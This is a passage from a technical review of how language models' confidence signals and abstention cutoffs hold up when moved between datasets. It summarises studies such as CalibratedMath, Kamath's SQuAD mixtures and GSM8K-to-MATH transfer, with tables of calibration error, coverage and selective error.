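The same paper also shows that one correction can work for several tasks. Kadavath and colleagues fine-tuned a model with human feedback to be helpful and harmless, and its probabilities on several existing tests looked badly miscalibrated. Dividing the model's log-odds by a single number, a temperature of 2.5, largely repaired the calibration on three tests. At that temperature, an option that the model had put at 95% in a two-way choice drops to 76%.

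If a single temperature calibrates the scores on every task, then a single cutoff on the corrected scores limits the selective error on every task. One temperature can be enough when fine-tuning has inflated the model's confidence in much the same way on all tasks. The paper's experiment was quick and used token probabilities, which a black-box method can't access. The paper also warns that more intensive training might distort the scores in ways that no temperature can correct.

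### Stated confidence on arithmetic

Lin and colleagues studied the confidence a model states, a measure that is black-box once training is over. They built CalibratedMath, a suite of 21 types of arithmetic task, subdivided by number of digits and format. GPT-3 did some of these tasks reliably and failed almost completely at others.

They trained the model on the addition and subtraction tasks. Each training example consisted of a question, GPT-3's own answer, and a confidence equal to GPT-3's accuracy on questions of that type. If GPT-3 got 59% of a type right, every example of that type was labeled "59%", whether or not its answer was correct. The labels therefore trained the model to tell easy types of question from hard ones, but did not directly train it to tell right answers from wrong ones within a type. About 10,000 examples were available, but they stopped training after about 2,700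 because more did not help.

One of the two test sets, "Multi-answer", has questions with several correct answers, such as naming a prime number below 208. It was much easier for GPT-3 than the training set, with a median accuracy over question types of 65% compared with 21%. The other, "Multiply-divide", was slightly harder than the training set. The table gives the mean squared error (the Brier score in percent) and the calibration error in percentage points.

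| Confidence signal | Multi-answer: squared error | Multi-answer: calibration error | Multiply-divide: squared error | Multiply-divide: calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated as a number | 22.0 | 16.4 | 15.5 | 19.0 |
| Stated as one of five labels | 29.0 | 24.0 | 12.7 | 10.6 |
| Probability of the answer's own text, no training | 37.4 | 33.7 | 10.4 | 9.4 |
| Probability of "True", trained | 33.7 | 38.4 | 11.7 | 7.1 |
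| Same constant for every question | 34.1 | 31.1 | 15.3 | 8.5 |

The constant in the last row is the value that scored best on the training set. Its calibration error is the difference in base accuracy between the training and test questions. Its squared error is *p*(1 − *p*) plus the square of that difference, where *p* is the base accuracy on the test questions. Solving for *p* gives base accuracies of about 57% on Multi-answer and 18% on Multiply-divide, which imply about 26% on the training set.

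Confidence stated as a number was by far the best signal on Multi-answer. The model's confidence evidently rose because these questions were easier, but it did not rise far enough, and a cutoff tuned on addition and subtraction would have made the model decline many questions it had answered correctly. On Multiply-divide, the same signal had more than twice the calibration error of the constant, and the two signals based on token probabilities did much better.

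A harsher comparison is with somebody who knows only the target's base accuracy and gives it as the confidence for every question. By the same formula, their squared error would be about 24.4 on Multi-answer and 14.6 on Multiply-divide. Stated confidence as a number beats this by a little on the first set and loses to it on the second. (A constant is of no use for abstention, of course, because it cannot rank anything.)

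Lin and colleagues also reversed the experiment and trained on multiplication and division. Calibration error was 9.9 on addition and subtraction but 40.7 on Multi-answer, slightly worse than the constant baseline's 39.5. Confidences above 50% were rare in this harder training set, and the model seems to output only confidence values that appeared in training. With a cutoff of 0.6, a model trained this way might answer almost none of the easy questions.

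The model had learned more than a few rules about long numbers and difficult operations, since a simple statistical model that used the number of digits, the operation and the number format did worse than the five-label version on both sets. With fifty examples in the prompt and no training, the model was calibrated nearly as well as with fine-tuning. Lin and colleagues suggest that GPT-3 already had some internal information about its uncertainty and learned to express it. They also acknowledge that the change of domain was narrow, because difficulty changed a great deal but content and format did not. They left subjects such as history and biology to future work.

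### Later work on trained confidence

Kapoor, Gruver and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models Must Be Taught to Know What They Don't Know*, tested a much wider range of subjects. They collected about 20,000 graded answers from 16 datasets and trained a small set of added weights in six open models to predict whether a given answer was correct, using a token probability as the score. Training on around 1,000 graded answers worked almost as well as training on all 20,000. On MMLU, an exam-style test in 57 subjects, the score worked about equally well in the social sciences, which the training data hardly covered, as in other fields. It also carried over between multiple-choice and open-ended questions, though less easily from multiple-choice to open-ended.

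They also compared black-box signals on the open-ended questions. Signals based on repeated sampling could be well calibrated but ranked answers very poorly. Stated confidence ranked them better but was usually poorly calibrated, even after a temperature correction.

During training, Kapoor and colleagues added a penalty that kept the model's predictions close to those of the original model. The penalty raised AUROC only slightly, from 70.2% to 71.6%, but reduced calibration error from 29.9% to 10.8%. Two versions of a score with almost the same AUROC can thus need quite different cutoffs.

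Their hardest test was code, which the training data did not include at all. Three models tried 62 easy programming problems, and the researchers compared the trained score with an untrained version of P(True):

| Model | Problems solved | AUROC, untrained | AUROC, trained | Calibration error, untrained | Calibration error, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2 7B | 3.2% | 56.9% | 80.0% | 41.0% | 46.4% |
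| Mistral 7B | 27.4% | 66.2% | 85.1% | 70.2% | 21.4% |
| Mistral 7B Instruct | 21.0% | 47.1% | 70.2% | 52.7% | 56.1% |

Training improved the ranking for all three models but made calibration slightly worse for two of them. All of these scores had already been corrected with a temperature fitted on questions from the non-coding datasets. Unlike the temperature of 2.5 in 2022, this correction did not carry over, and the untrained scores still had calibration errors between 41 and 70 percentage points. The sample is small, and LLaMA-2 solved only two problems, so its AUROC of 80% means little. Its calibration error of 46.4 points is more informative, because for a model that is right 3% of the time, it implies an average confidence between about 43% and 50%. No cutoff could have made that system useful, because it had only two right answers.

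Kapoor and colleagues also tested what the trained score depends on. They replaced the answers in the training data with wrong ones but kept the original labels, so a model could learn only which questions tend to be answered wrongly. The resulting score was surprisingly good, though clearly worse than the normal one. The model therefore partly learns which topics are risky, which is of little help on a topic it has never seen. In another test, Mistral 7B was better at judging LLaMA-2 7B's answers than LLaMA-2 itself was. A developer could therefore get a trained score for a commercial model that returns only text by training an open model to judge its answers.

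Methods fitted to trivia still did not carry over to mathematical reasoning. Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025), in *No Answer Needed*, built a simpler method similar to P(IK) for six newer models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. They averaged each model's internal activity over trivia questions it got right and over those it got wrong, then scored a new question by where its activity fell along the line between the two averages. AUROC was 0.73 to 0.83 on trivia, 0.73 to 0.88 on naming the country of a city, and 0.78 to 0.86 on simple arithmetic. On GSM8K it was only 0.50 to 0.60, however many trivia questions they used. Size did not solve the problem, since the largest model had the best AUROC on trivia but only 0.499 on GSM8K. Transfer can also fail between two mathematics datasets. *Monitoring the Internal Monologue* (2026) found that features of a model's internal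 states that predict errors carried over between categories of problem but not between GSM8K and MATH, another set of mathematics problems.

Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues also trained a classifier on only the question text. It ranked trivia questions better than the internal score did for five of the six models, but on simple arithmetic its AUROC was between 0.34 and 0.53, below chance for all but one model. Abstaining based on such a score could easily raise the error rate. The models' stated confidence, which needed no training, had an AUROC of only 0.50 to 0.64 on trivia, although it reached 0.91 on arithmetic for the largest model.

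The best evidence on a black-box signal comes from Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*. They used reinforcement learning to train Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, to write an answer and then a confidence. The reward was 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, minus the squared difference between the stated confidence and that score. They prove that the model maximises this reward by giving the answer most likely to be right and stating its true probability of being correct. They trained one version on HotpotQA with some of the supporting passages removed, and another on mathematics problems. For comparison, they trained a separate classifier to judge the answers of a model that had learned from right-or-wrong rewards alone.

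| Training data and signal | AUROC, same domain | AUROC, other datasets | Calibration error, same domain | Calibration error, other datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA, stated confidence | 0.69 | 0.68 | 0.03 | 0.21 |
| HotpotQA, separate classifier | 0.66 | 0.58 | 0.07 | 0.24 |
| Mathematics, stated confidence | 0.67 | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.25 |
| Mathematics, separate classifier | 0.78 | 0.55 | 0.10 | 0.33 |

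The figures for other datasets are averages over six datasets for the HotpotQA model and five for the mathematics model. After the first model was trained on HotpotQA, its stated confidence ranked answers about as well on other datasets as on HotpotQA, but its calibration error was seven times as large. The mathematics classifier ranked answers better than any other signal on mathematics and worse than any other on the other datasets, so a developer who chose a signal by its results on the source questions would have chosen the one that did worst elsewhere.

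Damani and colleagues note that calibration error outside the training domain is often still high in absolute terms, although their method reduces it considerably compared with ordinary training, which left an error of 0.46 on the same six datasets. *CALIBER* (2026), which trained models on mathematics to give a confidence both before and after reasoning, also reduced calibration error on trivia and graduate-level science questions compared with the best single-confidence method. For the HotpotQA model, a cutoff of 0.8 on stated confidence would have come close to guaranteeing a selective error below 20% on the kind of question it was trained on. The cutoff gives no such guarantee on the other datasets, where the gap between confidence and accuracy averaged 21 points.

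## Question-answering systems tuned on one dataset and tested on others

In 2020 Kamath and colleagues studied how a question-answering system should decide when to abstain if users mix familiar and unfamiliar questions. Their system was BERT, a 2018 language model that is tiny by current standards. It answered each question by selecting words from a passage. They trained it on SQuAD, a set of questions about Wikipedia passages, and tested it on equal mixtures of SQuAD and one of five other datasets. They used the probability BERT gave its chosen answer as the confidence signal, so the method was not strictly black-box.

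BERT's base accuracy was 81% on SQuAD, but only 48% on TriviaQA, 45% on HotpotQA, 43% on Natural Questions, 40% on NewsQA and 18% on SearchQA. A developer who wanted 80% accuracy and had only SQuAD to tune on would have set no cutoff, because the system already met the target. Between 52% and 82% of its answers on the other datasets would then have been wrong.

### The same probability on two datasets

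When BERT gave an answer a probability of 0.6, it was right about 80% of the time on SQuAD and about 45% of the time on the other datasets. Its probabilities fell on unfamiliar questions, but not enough. Part of the gap comes from grading, because SQuAD's test questions accept several answers while its training questions supply only one. When Kamath and colleagues accepted only one answer per question, the probabilities were well calibrated on SQuAD but still too high on the other datasets.

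The table compares the average coverage of raw probability and an error predictor on the mixtures. The error predictor is a small separate classifier trained to tell whether BERT's answer is right.

| Confidence signal | Coverage at 80% accuracy | Coverage at 90% accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Raw probability | 48.2% | 21.1% |
| Error predictor trained on SQuAD | 53.7% | 26.7% |
| Error predictor trained on SQuAD and a third dataset | 56.1% | 29.4% |
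| Perfect ranking | 74.9% | 66.6% |

The last row is the limit set by base accuracy. BERT answered 59.9% of the mixed questions correctly on average, so it could answer at most 74.9% of them (59.9% divided by 0.8) at 80% accuracy. All of these cutoffs were chosen in hindsight, using the test labels.

An appendix to the paper splits the answers by dataset, which nearly shows how one cutoff performs in two domains. The first and third rows below come from the paper's figures for raw probability at 80% accuracy. The other rows are calculated from them and are approximate because each of the five mixtures had its own cutoff.

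| | SQuAD | Other datasets |
|---|---|---|
| Base accuracy | 81% | 39% |
| Share of questions answered | 59% | 37% |
| Selective error | 7.5% | 42% |
| Pass rate of right answers (C) | 0.68 | 0.55 |
| Pass rate of wrong answers (W) | 0.24 | 0.25 |

The system was therefore wrong on 42% of the unfamiliar questions it answered, even though its overall accuracy was 80%. Wrong answers passed the cutoff about equally often in both halves, and right answers passed only somewhat less often in the unfamiliar half. The odds that an answer that passed was right fell from about 12 to 1 on SQuAD to 1.4 to 1 on the unfamiliar questions. Lower base accuracy reduced the odds by a factor of 6.7, while the change in pass rates reduced them by a factor of only 1.3. So the score separated right from wrong answers nearly as well on the unfamiliar questions, and the cutoff failed mainly because those questions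 were harder.

Kamath and colleagues varied the share of SQuAD questions in the test set from none to all, and trained the error predictor on matching proportions. Raw probability fell clearly behind the error predictor only on mixtures. It did about as well at both extremes, because only the order of the answers matters within one dataset, and BERT's probabilities ordered them reasonably well. In a mixture, an answer from an unfamiliar dataset with a probability of 0.65 ranks above a SQuAD answer with 0.6, although the SQuAD answer is much more likely to be right.

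Changing the proportions of question types can affect a cutoff even when every type is familiar. Salem, Pontes and colleagues (2026), in *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models*, found that a mild change in the mix of question groups made a standard cutoff exceed its error limit in up to 47% of trials.

### Learning about errors from a third dataset

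The error predictor was a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees. Its seven features were the length of the passage, the length of the answer, and BERT's five highest probabilities. Kamath and colleagues trained it on 1,600 SQuAD questions and 1,600 from a third dataset, which represented unfamiliar questions that the developer could foresee. They always tested it on a different dataset.

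It beat raw probability for every pair of datasets, but the gain depended on how similar the two were. TriviaQA and SearchQA helped each other most, probably because both use snippets of web pages as passages, and NewsQA helped both. No dataset helped much with HotpotQA, probably because its questions require combining several facts. A developer who adds a second labelled dataset can thus expect the largest gain from one that resembles the target, but such a dataset is hard to choose when the target is unknown.

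Passage length was an important feature, and removing it lowered coverage at 80% accuracy from 56.1% to 51.7%. Long passages contain more possible answers, but length also differs between datasets, so the predictor may partly have learned to recognise unfamiliar material. A classifier that judged only whether a question came from SQuAD did poorly, with 37.9% coverage, because BERT still answered many unfamiliar questions correctly. Training BERT on an edition of SQuAD that includes unanswerable questions did not help either.

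The gain in coverage also came, unexpectedly, from the familiar SQuAD questions. By the same arithmetic as above, the predictor raised the share of these questions answered from 59% to 76%, while the share of unfamiliar questions answered stayed at about 36%. Selective error on the unfamiliar questions fell only slightly, from 42% to 40%.

Some answers graded as errors were acceptable. Kamath and colleagues inspected 100 confident errors on TriviaQA by a predictor that had also trained on NewsQA. In 62 of them, BERT had given a valid alternative answer or had selected a slightly different span of text from the reference answer. On HotpotQA, the share was 34%. These percentages do not apply to all errors, because the sample came from the most confident ones. Still, grading can account for part of a change in error rate between datasets.

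*Pinocchio* (Hayes, Pal and colleagues, 2026) describes a much stronger successor that takes only text and images as input. It is a single error predictor trained on the answers of seven models, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6, to questions from 20 benchmarks. Its AUROC on held-out questions was 0.86, against 0.61 for the models' stated confidence. Leaving benchmarks out of the training data changed the AUROC by only 0.002 on average. However, the 20 benchmarks cover seven fields, so a benchmark that is left out probably closely resembles one still in the training data.

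That result concerns ranking. When Hayes and colleagues applied the predictor to four open models it had not trained on, the ranking carried over, with an AUROC still about 0.8, but the calibration error was between 0.21 and 0.30, compared with 0.11 for the models it had trained on. A cutoff chosen for the original models could easily have been wrong for the new ones. Hayes and colleagues also measured agreement among answers sampled from LLaMA-3.1-8B. Agreement worked as expected on easy questions with short answers, but it ranked answers to the hard benchmarks hardly better than chance, so no cutoff would work well on those benchmarks.

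*Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (2026) reports that one version of its method, a learned score based on token probabilities, was well calibrated on the data it was learned from. On other mathematics datasets, it did worse than the raw probabilities it was meant to improve. The paper suggests that the relation between token probability and agreement changes between datasets.

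### Cutoffs tuned separately for four tasks

Feng and colleagues compared 11 existing ways of abstaining on three models: Mistral-7B, LLaMA2-70B and a GPT-3.5 version of ChatGPT. They used four multiple-choice tasks:

- MMLU, the exam-style test
- Knowledge Crosswords, in which the model fills gaps in a network of linked facts
- Hellaswag, a test of common sense
- Propaganda, in which the model names the persuasion tactic in a news article.

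Two of the 11 methods apply a cutoff to a black-box signal, either stated confidence or agreement among five sampled answers. Each task had its own held-out questions, from 231 for Propaganda to 1,094 for Knowledge Crosswords, so these comparisons never tested a cutoff on a dataset other than the one used to tune it.

The scores nevertheless meant different things on different tasks. For Mistral-7B, the calibration error of stated confidence was 0.17 on MMLU, 0.21 on Hellaswag, 0.27 on Knowledge Crosswords and 0.38 on Propaganda. For agreement, it was 0.29, 0.21, 0.34 and 0.28 on the same four tasks, in that order. This version of calibration error treats one minus the confidence as the probability that the system should abstain. The error for agreement varied less across tasks, but agreement was not well calibrated on any of them.

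The paper does not report coverage, but coverage can be calculated from two metrics it does report. Effective reliability equals coverage × (2 × accuracy on the answered questions − 1), and solving for coverage gives the following for ChatGPT.

| Task | Base accuracy (approximate) | Stated confidence: coverage | Stated confidence: selective error | Agreement: coverage | Agreement: selective error |
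|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 69% | 99% | 31% | 80% | 23% |
| Knowledge Crosswords | 60% | about 100% | 40% | 79% | 36% |
| Hellaswag | 67% | about 100% | 33% | 73% | 25% |
| Propaganda | 40% | 14% | 56% | 79% | 60% |

On three tasks, the tuned cutoff on stated confidence let the model answer almost every question. Apparently, wrong answers outnumbered right ones at almost no level of ChatGPT's stated confidence. On Propaganda, where the model got most questions wrong, the same tuning rule produced a cutoff that declined 86% of them. Feng and colleagues did not test the MMLU cutoff on Propaganda, but if it had let most questions through there too, about 60% of the answers would have been wrong.

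Tuning can also fail without any change of domain. The agreement cutoff for Propaganda had an abstain accuracy (the share of correct decisions to answer or decline) of 0.44, while declining every question would have scored about 0.60. Perhaps 231 held-out questions were too few, and five samples allow only a handful of distinct scores.

Some methods failed completely. Feng and colleagues report that models often gave no confidence estimate when the request for one came after a long news article. For methods that rely on a cutoff, a good one was hard to find when base accuracy was too low. A version of ChatGPT fine-tuned to abstain declined every question in Knowledge Crosswords, because the held-out set contained so many questions it should decline.

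### Whether held-out tuning harms generalisation

Feng and colleagues argue that methods tuned on a held-out set generalise poorly across domains. Their direct evidence comes from a model fine-tuned on held-out questions. The training data paired each question with its answer if the original model had got it right, and with a message declining to answer if the model had got it wrong. When they changed the dataset or the language model between training and testing, abstain accuracy fell by as much as 33.8%.

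The large drop was measured on a fine-tuned model, not on a cutoff moved between datasets. Fine-tuning adjusts many weights, and the model can learn to refuse questions that resemble those it failed in training, regardless of whether it can answer them. Moving a cutoff leaves the answers and scores unchanged. If the cutoff is in the wrong place but the score still ranks answers well, a developer with some labelled questions can correct it by changing one number. The fine-tuned model can't be corrected this way. Abstain accuracy also depends on base accuracy, *p*, since a system that always declines scores 1 − *p*, so part of a drop between datasets could reflect a difference in difficulty.

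The claim may well be true of cutoffs too. Changes in base accuracy and pass rates give good reason to expect it, and the very different coverage of ChatGPT's tuned cutoffs also suggests it. But the 33.8% figure is not evidence of how large the loss would be.

### Asking other models to review or challenge an answer

Feng and colleagues propose consulting other models instead, which needs no held-out set. In the review method, a judge model marks an answer true or false after reading three reviewers' comments. The reviewers can be other models, or the same model after it has written background passages on the facts, common sense and mathematics involved. The second version is called self-review below.

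The judge can make the same mistake as the reviewers. When asked who kills Tony in *West Side Story*, one model correctly answered Chino, but two of the three reviewers said it was Bernardo, and the judge rejected the right answer. On MMLU, the judge followed the majority 84% of the time.

In the challenge method, the model answers the question again after a passage supporting a different answer is added to the prompt. The system abstains if the model changes its answer in at least two of three trials. In one example, a passage claimed that drivers should honk at a flashing red light, but the model still answered "stop", which counted towards accepting that answer.

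These methods have no cutoff to tune, but they still use one. "Most of three trials" is a cutoff fixed in advance, and a judge's true-or-false verdict depends on an implicit cutoff inside the model. Either may be stricter in some domains than in others. The same calculation as before gives ChatGPT's coverage and error.

| Task | Self-review: coverage | Self-review: selective error | Challenge: coverage | Challenge: selective error |
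|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 64% | 16% | 34% | 5% |
| Knowledge Crosswords | 30% | 21% | 5% | 13% |
| Hellaswag | 46% | 12% | 20% | 6% |
| Propaganda | 19% | 32% | 18% | 39% |

Both methods made fewer errors than the tuned cutoffs on every task but left many more questions unanswered. Coverage fell on the harder tasks, as it should, but not enough to hold the error steady. The challenge method's selective error was about seven times as high on Propaganda as on MMLU.

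With Mistral-7B, self-review had an abstain accuracy of 0.564 on MMLU but only 0.313 on Knowledge Crosswords, where declining every question would have scored about 0.75. The paper's other metrics imply that the model accepted more of its own answers on Knowledge Crosswords (about 75%) than on MMLU (about 41%), although Knowledge Crosswords was much harder, and that 79% of the answers it accepted there were wrong. Review by other models was far steadier, with an abstain accuracy between 0.63 and 0.76 on the four tasks, and the challenge method ranged from 0.60 to 0.70. The tuned cutoffs were about as steady, ranging from 0.62 to 0.71 for stated confidence and from 0.61 to 0.79 for agreement. However, they were tuned on labelled questions from each task, so this comparison cannot show which approach would do better in a domain without labels.

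Choosing the wording of the prompts may also have been a form of tuning. Feng and colleagues reworded the self-review and challenge prompts three times each and tested the new versions with Mistral-7B on MMLU. All six scored lower than the originals, by between 2 and 7 points of abstain accuracy. That could be chance, or the original wording may have suited the models and questions used to develop it.

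Gourabathina, Padhi and colleagues (2026), in *Answering the Wrong Question*, retested both methods on nine datasets and four newer models, with a single model playing every role. For gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, the challenge method's abstain accuracy ranged from 0.49 on questions about social stereotypes to 0.85 on grade-school mathematics. Stated confidence with a tuned cutoff had a similar spread on the same datasets, from 0.41 to 0.80. Averaged over all models and datasets, the challenge method scored 0.576 and stated confidence 0.543, but the challenge method did worse with a version of Qwen trained on the reasoning of DeepSeek-R1. Gourabathina and colleagues also point to evidence that language models tend to make the same mistakes, which limits what a second opinion can catch.

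A second model can supply a graded score in place of a verdict. In *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal*, Gorbett and Jana (2026) ran a second model over the first model's answer and measured how improbable the words were under the second model. This requires the second model's token probabilities, so only the answering model can be a black box. On MMLU the average AUROC was 0.73, compared with 0.59 for a score based on the first model's own uncertainty. A related score, the second model's general uncertainty while processing the answer, did better on TriviaQA. Gorbett and Jana suggest abstaining when the improbability score is high, which needs no labelled data. Someone still has to choose the cutoff and decide which of the two scores to use in a new domain.

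In *When the Model Shouldn't Cite*, Rushdi, Khan and Akengin collected seven model outputs for each quotation from the Qur'an or the Hadith, used the disagreement among the outputs as the score, and tuned the cutoff on part of their labelled data. Accuracy reached 94% when the system declined 44% of the cases. They describe the method as reusable across tasks, but they would need labelled examples from each new task to set the cutoff the same way.

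## Agreement cutoffs moved between datasets

Feng and colleagues tuned a separate cutoff for every task, and Kamath and colleagues chose theirs with the test labels. In an appendix to *Pause and Reflect*, Gu and colleagues set a cutoff on one dataset and used it unchanged on another, which neither of the other groups did.

### From GSM8K to MATH and back

The two datasets were GSM8K (grade-school word problems) and MATH (competition problems). Three small open models each wrote 16 solutions to every problem: Gemma-4-E4B from Google, Qwen3-1.7B from Alibaba, and R1-Qwen-1.5B, a Qwen model that DeepSeek trained to imitate its R1 reasoning model.

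The confidence score was similar to the agreement rate, but it was the winning answer's share of a weighted vote. A separate reward model, trained to judge the quality of solutions, scored each of the 16, and better solutions counted for more. The reward model takes only text as input, so the method still doesn't need access to the answering model's internals. In tests within one dataset, weighting made little difference to the accuracy of the answers given but often let the system answer more questions. With a 5% error limit on MATH, for example, Qwen3-1.7B answered 63% of questions with weighting and 58% without. A cutoff on plain agreement would probably transfer in a similar way, but Gu and colleagues did not test one across datasets.

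The target was a confident-error rate (wrong answers as a share of all questions) of 5% or 10%. For each target, they took the lowest cutoff that met it on 200 labelled source questions, with a small correction for sample size. This allowed nine wrong answers out of 200 at the 5% target and 19 at the 10% target. They then applied the cutoff to the whole other dataset and repeated this with 20 different draws of source questions. The table shows averages.

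| Target | Model | Cutoff set on → used on | Base accuracy | Confident-error rate | Coverage | Selective error | Difficulty factor | Pass-rate factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | Gemma-4-E4B | GSM8K → MATH | 91% → 59% | 34.1% | 89.5% | 38.0% | 4.58 | 1.70 |
| 5% | Gemma-4-E4B | MATH → GSM8K | 59% → 91% | 0% | 0% | none given | 0.23 | undefined |
| 5% | R1-Qwen-1.5B | GSM8K → MATH | 87% → 62% | 15.0% | 65.6% | 22.6% | 2.93 | 1.14 |
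| 5% | R1-Qwen-1.5B | MATH → GSM8K | 62% → 87% | 0.8% | 36.1% | 2.2% | 0.33 | 0.54 |
| 5% | Qwen3-1.7B | GSM8K → MATH | 73% → 72% | 4.3% | 61.2% | 6.9% | 1.07 | 0.90 |
| 5% | Qwen3-1.7B | MATH → GSM8K | 71% → 74% | 5.9% | 66.0% | 8.8% | 0.89 | 1.46 |
| 10% | Gemma-4-E4B | GSM8K → MATH | 91% → 59% | 40.9% | 99.4% | 41.1% | 4.58 | 1.06 |
| 10% | Gemma-4-E4B | MATH → GSM8K | 59% → 91% | 0.1% | 9.0% | 0.8% | 0.23 | 0.04 |
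| 10% | R1-Qwen-1.5B | GSM8K → MATH | 87% → 62% | 26.1% | 85.7% | 30.3% | 2.93 | 0.94 |
| 10% | R1-Qwen-1.5B | MATH → GSM8K | 62% → 87% | 2.1% | 64.5% | 3.2% | 0.33 | 0.66 |
| 10% | Qwen3-1.7B | GSM8K → MATH | 73% → 72% | 7.3% | 70.0% | 10.4% | 1.07 | 0.73 |
| 10% | Qwen3-1.7B | MATH → GSM8K | 71% → 74% | 14.0% | 82.1% | 16.9% | 0.89 | 1.65 |

The confident-error rate is (1 − *p*)W, where 1 − *p* is the share of questions the model gets wrong and W is the share of those wrong answers that pass the cutoff. From one dataset to another, the rate is multiplied by the ratio of the new 1 − *p* to the old (the difficulty factor) and by the ratio of the new W to the old (the pass-rate factor).

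### Too loose on MATH, too strict on GSM8K

On GSM8K itself, Gemma answered 86% of the questions with the 5% cutoff and got about 4% of all questions wrong. On MATH, with the same cutoff, it answered 89.5% and got 34.1% of all questions wrong. Monitoring coverage alone would have given almost no sign of this increase. The cutoff let through about half of Gemma's wrong answers on GSM8K and 83% on MATH, but most of the increase came from MATH being harder. Gemma's error rate before abstention is more than four times as high there.

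At the 10% target, the cutoff failed for a simpler reason. Gemma gets only about 9% of GSM8K wrong without abstaining, so a cutoff tuned on GSM8K needs to reject almost no answers. On MATH, that cutoff let through 99.4% of answers. BERT's accuracy on SQuAD would have misled a developer in the same way.

With the cutoff from GSM8K, R1-Qwen-1.5B answered 66% of MATH questions, and its error rate was three times the 5% target. Question difficulty accounts for nearly all of the excess. With a cutoff set on MATH questions, the model would have answered only 28% of them, with an error rate of 4.7%.

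With Gemma, the system declined every MATH question even when Gu and colleagues set the 5% cutoff with 200 labelled MATH questions. In more than nine of the 200, all 16 solutions had the same wrong answer. Such an answer has 100% of the vote however the solutions are weighted, so any cutoff that removes it also removes every other answer. Some of these answers may have been right, because Gu and colleagues found that for a larger model, Qwen3-14B, the automatic grader had rejected right MATH answers written in an equivalent form, such as −1/4 instead of −0.25. They report that such cases are rare on GSM8K.

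Cutoffs moved from MATH to GSM8K were far too strict. At the 5% target, R1-Qwen-1.5B answered 36% of GSM8K questions with the MATH cutoff, but would have answered 80% with a cutoff set on GSM8K. Gemma answered none, although it gets 91% of GSM8K questions right. At the 10% target, it answered 9%. The coverage and error figures imply that only about 10% of Gemma's right answers on GSM8K passed the very high cutoff for the 10% target, compared with about 30% on MATH. Near-total agreement was therefore rarer on the easier dataset, which would be hard to guess from base accuracy.

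### A move to easier questions that raised the error

These results might suggest that a cutoff is safe to move as long as the new questions are no harder than the old ones, because if the model makes fewer mistakes, fewer of them can get past the cutoff.

Qwen3-1.7B is a counterexample. It gets 71.8% of MATH questions right and 74.0% of GSM8K questions, so GSM8K is slightly easier for it. Yet with the cutoff tuned on MATH for a 10% error target, it gave wrong answers to 14.0% of GSM8K questions. Before the cutoff was applied, wrong answers were 0.89 times as common on GSM8K as on MATH, which alone would have lowered the error to about 8.5%. But wrong answers passed the cutoff 1.65 times as often, at a rate of about 54% on GSM8K compared with 32% on MATH. Right answers passed at nearly the same rate on both datasets, a little over 90%, so the score was worse at separating right answers from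 wrong ones on GSM8K.

The choice of the 200 tuning questions probably does not explain the miss. The error had a standard deviation of only 2.6 percentage points over the 20 draws, and the same procedure averaged 9.8% error on other MATH questions. Moving the cutoff the other way, from GSM8K to the slightly harder MATH, was safe for this model, with an error of 7.3%. Qwen3-1.7B seems to repeat its mistakes more consistently on grade-school problems than on competition problems, though the paper does not examine why.

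Gu and colleagues comment that Qwen3-1.7B, which has similar base accuracy on both datasets, stays close to the target in both directions. That is fair compared with Gemma's 40.9%, and it fits three of Qwen's four results. It is hard to apply to the fourth, where the error was about 14% against a 10% limit and one answer in six was wrong. A developer who checked only that the model was about as accurate on the new questions as on the old ones would have had no warning of this.

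*When Should LLMs Be Less Specific?* (2026) reports a more successful transfer. Cutoffs set on LongFact, a benchmark of long factual answers, kept error rates on FactScore, a similar benchmark, broadly near their targets, especially the strict ones. Transfer between two similar benchmarks may be easier than transfer between trivia and medicine. The results are also averages over several models, so a model with too many errors could offset one with too few.

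### How often wrong answers coincide

In *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, Althoubi (2026) had eight open models answer every question in five benchmarks eight times each, then calculated the probability that two of a model's wrong answers to the same question are identical. The Qwen3 models can answer with or without writing out their reasoning first, using the same weights, so Althoubi could compare each model's results with reasoning on and off. The table gives the results for Qwen3-32B on four of the benchmarks. On the fifth, it made too few errors with reasoning on for a reliable figure. The third column shows what the probability would be if wrong answers were spread evenly over the available options.

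| Benchmark | Answer format | Even spread | Reasoning off | Reasoning on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME, competition mathematics | a number | near 0% | 10% | 19% |
| MATH-500, a part of MATH | open-ended | near 0% | 30% | 49% |
| MMLU-Pro, exam questions | ten options | 11% | 59% | 77% |
| GPQA, graduate-level science | four options | 33% | 61% | 74% |

Wrong answers coincided far more often on the two multiple-choice benchmarks than on the two mathematics benchmarks, so a cutoff tuned on open-ended mathematics would probably let through a larger share of wrong answers on a multiple-choice test. The number of options explains at most part of the difference, since MMLU-Pro has nine wrong options per question and GPQA has three, yet wrong answers coincided about equally often on both. Most multiple-choice questions seem to have one or two wrong options that the model picks much more often than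 the rest. The rate also differed between the two mathematics benchmarks, although neither offers any options.

Reasoning made wrong answers coincide more often in all ten comparisons (two model sizes on five benchmarks). It also made wrong answers less common, reducing the average share of questions on which fewer than half of the samples were right from 37% to 14%. These changes have opposite effects on the error, so a developer who turns reasoning on without resetting the cutoff could raise or lower it.

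### A 0.8 cutoff on graduate-level science

Ding (2026) shows in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* that answers with a high agreement rate can often be wrong on GPQA. Fifty-three students in a graduate course drew 50 answers per question from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 models. The largest, GPT-4.1, a frontier model at its release in April 2025, had an agreement rate of at least 0.8 in 77% of cases, and 48% of those answers were wrong.

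Without a cutoff, 52% of the model's answers were wrong. Declining nearly a quarter of the questions lowered the error rate by only about four percentage points, because about 83% of right answers and 71% of wrong answers reached the 0.8 cutoff.

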